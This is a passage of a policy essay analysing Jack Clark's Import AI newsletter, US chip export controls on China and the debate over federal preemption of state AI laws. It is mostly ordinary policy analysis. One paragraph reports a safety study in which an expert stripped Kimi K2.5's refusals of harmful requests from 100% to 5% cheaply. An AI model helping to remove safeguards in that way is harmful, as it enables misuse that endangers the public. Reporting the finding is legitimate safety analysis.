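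The other is AscendGYM, the tuning benchmark that Clark covered in issue 482 and thought could help close the gap with Western chips. Anthropic's Opus 5 was the best model at tuning Huawei's chips, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then the Chinese GLM-5.3. Clark reports the ranking without comment, though it is awkward for both the US policy of restricting chips and Anthropic. AscendGYM weakens the second premise only a little, because better software can bring a chip closer to its theoretical speed but can't add to SMIC's manufacturing capacity.

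### Enforcement

Issue 393 raised an unusual worry about the third premise. The start-up Prime Intellect had trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers scattered across several countries. The chips ran at 36% of their theoretical speed when spread around the world, compared with 43% with no communication between sites. The newsletter suggested that companies under export controls, such as DeepSeek, could pool their chips in the same way. They could, and this would make large training runs harder to spot, but it would not increase the total number of chips in China.

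Amodei responded to concerns about smuggling by arguing that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He said a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. This is a sensible argument about smuggling, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without smuggling anything. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies were using the cloud to get around the controls and were also buying large volumes of advanced chips legally.

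The government has made things worse by moving slowly. Reports of a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, appeared in July 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the rule, which followed on 2 December. RAND thinks Chinese firms used those months to stockpile enough memory to keep domestic chip production going for a while.

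In *Import AI 421*, Clark described tools that MIRI thinks governments would need to halt dangerous AI work, including tracking chips through distributors, building location tracking into them and inspecting data centres. He said society ought to have the ability to stop. Most of these tools would also help enforce export controls, a use he doesn't discuss there.

### How large is the lead, and is it worth having?

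The same issue covered Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 65.8 on a test of real programming problems, compared with 72.5 for Anthropic's best model. Clark expected alarm in Washington, but judged that Kimi was "a few months behind the US frontier", as DeepSeek had been. Users complained that it was slow, and Moonshot promised to buy more machines. The slowness would be consistent with the controls hurting most when a company has to serve many customers, though any popular new product can run short of computers.

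By April 2026 Clark's view had hardly changed. After reading a safety study of the next version, K2.5, he wrote that Chinese models were somewhat behind the Western frontier, "but not that far behind". The study found that an expert could cut K2.5's refusals of harmful requests on a standard test from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work. If the main fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI, a lead of a few months only delays the problem.

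Amodei thinks the lead matters because AI may speed up AI research. Issue 481 has more encouraging evidence for him, from a benchmark in which AI agents receive money to spend on building better models. With $10 a task, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gained 45.4 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 25.5. With $200, the gains were 58.8 and 29.6, so Opus also made much better use of the extra money. This is only one benchmark, but it tests the ability that could make a short lead grow.

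Another part of Amodei's case now looks weaker. He wrote in January 2025 that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true", but Chinese laboratories were still making them more than a year later.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls. The drawbacks are easier to see, and include lost sales for American chipmakers and a stronger reason for China to build up Huawei. The controls probably slow Chinese laboratories, since their own engineers complain about the lack of chips. Whether a delay of months outweighs the drawbacks depends mostly on how soon AI can do most of its own research and whether the American government would use the time well.

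### What Clark told Congress

Clark testified before the House committee on China on 25 June 2025, two days after he congratulated Huawei's engineers in issue 417. He put chip controls first among his recommendations (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He wanted Congress to maintain and strengthen the controls, close the loopholes, and also restrict exports of some model weights. He said that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarianism with it.

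Issue 417 contains no such appeal, though someone can praise an engineer's work and still want to deny the engineer chips. Clark testified as Anthropic's head of policy, so his recommendations belong in the same category as the company's lobbying and the essay in which Amodei said the H20 should be banned.

The evidence in his testimony came largely from Anthropic's own tests. In these, R1 was about six months behind the American frontier in January 2025, and an updated version was about as far behind in May. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer.

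In September, Clark (2025) answered the committee's follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record*. He argued against the government's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Citing an advocacy group, he said the chip ran models about twice as fast as Huawei's 910C and 20% faster than the banned H100. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth in one quarter. He also cited a $390 million scheme to move servers to DeepSeek through Singapore, and backed a $303 million budget for BIS.

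The answers are less precise than the newsletter in places. Clark told the committee that Liang had admitted "earlier this year" to a fourfold "compute disadvantage", and linked it to a shortage of high-end chips. But issue 393 had reported Liang's interview in December 2024, and the figure in that issue was how much more compute Chinese laboratories needed for the same result. Another answer in the same document explains the figure correctly. Clark also wrote that R1 had "temporarily" narrowed the American lead from 18 months to six, although he found the same six-month gap in his own tests in May.

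His point about using the H20 to run models is sound. But he also said the chip would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models "in weeks rather than years", which is hard to believe because it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In its last days the Biden administration had tried to deal with smuggling and rented chips. The diffusion rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups and, as CSET explains, limited how many high-end chips a country could import. It also covered the weights of closed models and set security standards for data centres abroad. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would make smuggling and remote access harder, according to Fortune (2025). The Trump administration dropped it in May, saying that it burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries.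 Clark does not mention the rule in issue 397, two weeks after its publication, or in issue 417, six weeks after its withdrawal.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The administration blocked sales to China in April 2025 and said on 15 July that it would license them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Clark covered Pangu that April and Kimi K2 in July. Both items concern what Chinese laboratories can do with the chips they have, but neither issue mentions the H20, and his objections appear only in what he told Congress.

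In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American buyers won't face shortages. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers.

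*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the security think tank IST, found little sign that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, which is the usual argument for them. Beijing was still pushing its companies toward domestic chips, and could approve imports selectively or make companies buy Chinese chips as well. The H200s would help Chinese laboratories train better models, and American officials would struggle to check who was using the chips. If IST is right, the United States is giving up part of its lead and getting little in return.

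In June 2026 the administration still said that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Blackwell, should not go to China, but its policy on advanced chips had become less clear. That month David Feith, a former White House official, told senators that export controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026).

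Clark's comments from 2026 read as if the controls had barely changed. In issue 454, three months after the H200 rule, he wrote that China was being "starved of frontier compute" because it couldn't get H100s and similar chips in large volume. In issue 482, he again described the controls as forcing Chinese organisations onto Huawei. He doesn't mention in either issue that the rules had loosened and Nvidia could now apply to sell China a better chip than the H100. His description may still have been broadly true, since being allowed to apply for a licence doesn't guarantee delivery.

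Some members of Congress want to tighten the controls again. The Remote Access Security Act would make clear that export controls can cover chips rented through the cloud. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that at a House hearing in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado compared selling advanced chips to China with selling rockets to the Soviets during the race to the moon. He backed two other bills, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. The AI Overwatch Act would require the government to notify Congress before it approves such exports. The MATCH Act depends on support from allies such as Japan and South Korea.

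Experts at the same hearing urged Congress to act against chip smuggling. The previous September, Clark had described smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", but Amodei thought smugglers had very likely supplied some of DeepSeek's chips.

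## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Only the federal government can control exports, but any state can regulate an AI company that does business there. By December 2026, several states had passed general laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. The preemption debate is over whether Congress should block these state laws and what it should replace them with.

### What "preemption" can mean

People use the word for three quite different proposals.

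| Proposal | What happens to state AI laws | Federal rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | States can't enforce them for a set period | None | The 2025 budget proposal |
| Preempting standard | States can't enforce laws on the subjects the standard covers | One rule for the whole country | Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2025 |
| Federal minimum | States keep any law that is stricter | A floor | The main bills of December 2026 |

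Earlier federal laws have taken each of these approaches. States can't impose requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones, but they can set a minimum wage above the federal one. Congress has also blocked state rules without replacing them. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut federal regulation of them.

A person can therefore consistently oppose a moratorium on state AI laws and support federal preemption. Anthropic has done both, which explains some of the confusion about its position.

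### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Putting this provision in a budget bill was tactical, because a budget bill of this type needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

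*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how senators then reworked the proposal. They tied it to broadband funding, so a state would have to suspend its AI laws to get a share of new federal money. They also renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, and cut its length from ten years to five. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

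Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated the five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the proposal's main Senate sponsor, but withdrew her support the day before the vote. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the proposal.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), considers the moratorium unprecedented because it was so broad and came with no federal policy. The obvious comparison is the airline deregulation law, which was far narrower because states could still license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. Most supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write federal rules later, rather than defending it as deregulation.

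### What Import AI said at the time

None of the ten issues of Import AI that Clark published between May and July 2025 (numbers 412 to 421) mentions the moratorium or preemption. A few items discuss how governments should oversee AI companies, and they give some idea of what he wanted from a law, whether state or federal.

In issue 412, Clark covered a proposal for outsiders to check whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. The lightest version would use an ordinary accounting firm, and the most thorough would give reviewers access to unreleased models and their weights. Clark agreed that frontier development should have more oversight, but he worried about friction, because a company's own safety tests run at "computer speed" while auditors have to read documents and interview staff. He thought outside checks should ideally run at close to computer speed, but accepted that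 people might have to experiment with slower ones first.

Issue 413 comes closest to an argument for leaving states some power, though the argument comes from a paper on AI safety that doesn't discuss American federalism. The researchers want many bodies, from individuals to regulators, to share decisions about how AI should behave, because people will never agree on one set of values. Clark was generally sympathetic but thought a superintelligent system might overwhelm any such arrangement.

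The most relevant item is in issue 420, published in mid-July after the Senate vote. It covers a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that rules triggered by a model's training compute catch harmless models, and that rules on particular uses discourage people from adopting AI. It proposes that governments instead regulate the few large companies at the frontier, mostly to find out what they are doing. For example, a law might apply only to a company that trains a model above some amount of compute and also spends around $1 billion on research and development.

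Clark then said he had to step out of his "costume" as the writer of Import AI and speak as "Jack who is at Anthropic". He wrote that a tiny number of private companies are building extremely powerful technology, and that existing regulation doesn't give the public enough information about it. He called for more work of this kind, but didn't say whether the federal government or the states should write the rules.

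Clark also didn't mention that Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law about a week earlier. One of its suggested cutoffs was roughly $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, close to the figure in the paper. He did tell readers which role he was speaking in.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic said much more about the moratorium than Import AI did. By late May, Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* had reported that the company opposed the legislation containing it. On 5 June, Amodei argued in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was far too blunt because he expected AI to change the world fundamentally within as little as two years. He added that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

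Amodei sympathised with the worry about inconsistent state laws, but instead proposed a federal transparency standard. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test them, how they plan to limit serious risks such as threats to national security, and what they did to make a model safe before releasing it. Until Congress acted, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which a federal standard could then supersede.

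This would be a light rule. Amodei had asked for more in July 2023, when he told senators that the government should require tests and audits of powerful models. If a federal law requires only disclosure and overrides state laws on the same subject, a state that later decides disclosure isn't enough may be unable to require more.

Outside the newsletter, Clark was wary of at least one state bill. In June 2025 he wrote on social media that New York's RAISE Act might impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the bill, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and that courts generally keep the largest fines for severe violations. Bores's argument was stronger, because a company that can spend that much on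 training, even if it is small next to Google, isn't the struggling start-up that Clark's wording suggests.

Three months later Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The company preferred a federal law but was willing to back a state law much like its own proposal.

### The case for preemption

AI companies sell the same model in every state. If each state writes its own rules, a developer has to track up to fifty sets of them, and the strictest large state may decide how everyone's models work, even though voters in other states have no say in its laws. Bullock accepts much of this argument. He thinks frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate.

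He doubts that the burden is heavy so far, because most state AI bills never become law and he expects the vast majority of those that do to put no meaningful burden on developers. The frontier laws mostly support his view. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines. A patchwork becomes expensive when the laws conflict, or when every state requires its own version of the same costly procedure. This could happen with audits if other states follow Illinois and each sets different terms.

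Concern about small firms is a stronger argument for preempting some state laws than others. Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, applied to ordinary businesses as well as AI laboratories. Critics called it burdensome, and the law increased support for preemption before it took effect. But the main duties in California's and New York's frontier laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so concern about small firms doesn't justify overriding those laws.

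Competition with China is also a weak objection to the laws states have actually passed, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford to publish a safety plan. Chinese laboratories don't have to pay to comply with American state laws, however, and a slow approval process in a large state might reduce American companies' lead.

Bullock concedes that early regulation of a new technology can lock in mistakes, and that this strengthens the case for preempting early. Clark expressed a similar fear in 2024, when he called policy a ratchet. But a ten-year ban on state laws would also have been an early decision that was hard to undo.

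### The case against

Bullock's main argument is that American governments have never settled in advance who should regulate an important new technology, because nobody could know what problems it would bring. When electricity reached homes in the 1880s, for example, cities regulated it at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency power over interstate transmission and wholesale prices and left retail sales to the states. To divide up those powers in 1890, lawmakers would have had to foresee long-distance power lines.

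Supporters of preemption can reasonably reply that AI is moving faster than electricity did, and that a polarised Congress may no longer be capable of this kind of patient adjustment. But faster change also makes a long ban riskier. Bullock notes that ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when he wrote. He suggests that preemption last about two years and cover only narrow, well-understood types of law.

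He also argues that a moratorium would make federal rules less likely. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to accept a federal law in exchange, but they lose that reason if Congress grants the relief without one. Later events support him. Congress passed no frontier AI law in the seventeen months after the Senate vote. If the moratorium had survived, participating states could not have enforced many of their AI laws during that time, and nothing would have replaced them.

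A ban would also have deprived Congress of useful evidence, since state laws show which rules work and which mainly produce paperwork. Residents of other states may bear some of the burden of these laws. That is a fair complaint, but it supports striking down the laws that fail rather than preventing states from trying.

Dean Ball, a co-author of the Carnegie paper that Clark covered, proposed one compromise. Congress would pass a transparency law slightly stronger than the existing state ones and, in return, block four kinds of state law for three years: those on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is too broad but the balance is roughly right. A trade like this answers most of the objections to the moratorium, because Congress would know which laws it was blocking and would have something to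 put in their place.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*, a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, while humanity finds "true creatures", meaning powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems.

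Clark's policy proposals in the talk were milder than his imagery. He urged the public to make AI companies share economic data, monitor their products for harm to children and mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. He said the industry should spend less time trying to persuade people of its own fears and more time listening to theirs. He didn't mention state laws, preemption or any bill.

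David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for example by getting rules that keep out competitors. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) said the fight was as much about state regulation as federal regulation.

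The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, though not all. Amodei responded a week later in a longer statement, described in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He stressed the company's commitment to American leadership in AI and its support for start-ups, pointing out that many are Anthropic's customers and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. He also repeated that he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

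Sacks's criticism had some basis. In the talk, Clark predicts that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which can sound like a plan. Anthropic has also tended to favour rules requiring what it already does. But such rules also require few changes from other large laboratories with similar practices, and the state law Anthropic had just endorsed spares the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' activity is even less plausible, because states were also writing bills that legislators hardly needed Anthropic to suggest, on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots that act as therapists.

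### The December 2024 allegation

In a post on 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin alleged that in December 2024 Clark had tried to push Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, towards federal preemption of state AI laws. Sacks had made the opposite criticism six weeks before the post, blaming Anthropic for state regulation.

Samin offered no public evidence for this. He wrote that nobody had reported it before, that he was protecting his sources, and that he had seen documents supporting some of the post's unpublished claims, but he didn't say whether this was one of them. One reader objected that nobody could assess the allegation without knowing what Clark had said and what Obernolte already thought. Clark might have been discussing a plan that the congressman brought up. The objection is a good one, particularly because LawAI calls Obernolte a longtime advocate of preemption.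 An Anthropic employee disputed the post in general terms, saying that private information supported a very different conclusion, but didn't address this claim. Neither Clark nor Anthropic seems to have answered it publicly.

The allegation is therefore unproven. It also omits the most important detail, what Clark supposedly wanted in place of the state laws. If he was arguing for a federal standard that would override them, he was saying in private roughly what Amodei wrote in The New York Times six months later. If he wanted the state laws gone with no replacement, he was asking for something his company later fought.

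### Lawsuits, state laws and new bills

Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025, this time by trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill. That failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to make some broadband money conditional on states not having them, a similar condition to the one in the failed moratorium.

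The commerce argument may be hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

States kept legislating on AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the three main state laws on frontier developers.

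| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

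The Illinois audits are the kind of slow, human procedure Clark worried about in issue 412. They also go beyond the disclosure Amodei proposed in 2025.

In 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Nolan writes in *Congress Finally Wrote the Preemption Down* that the draft would impose a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would not affect state laws on how people use and deploy them. LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

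Anthropic asked Congress that year to keep state laws in place until a federal scheme exists. This is consistent with what Amodei wrote in 2025, but clearer about the order. The approach would avoid the gap in regulation that the moratorium would have created, but it leaves open whether a state could keep a stricter law once the federal scheme is in place.

None of the main AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican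 backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These bills would do less than Amodei's proposal to give companies a single national rule, since Illinois could still require its own audits.
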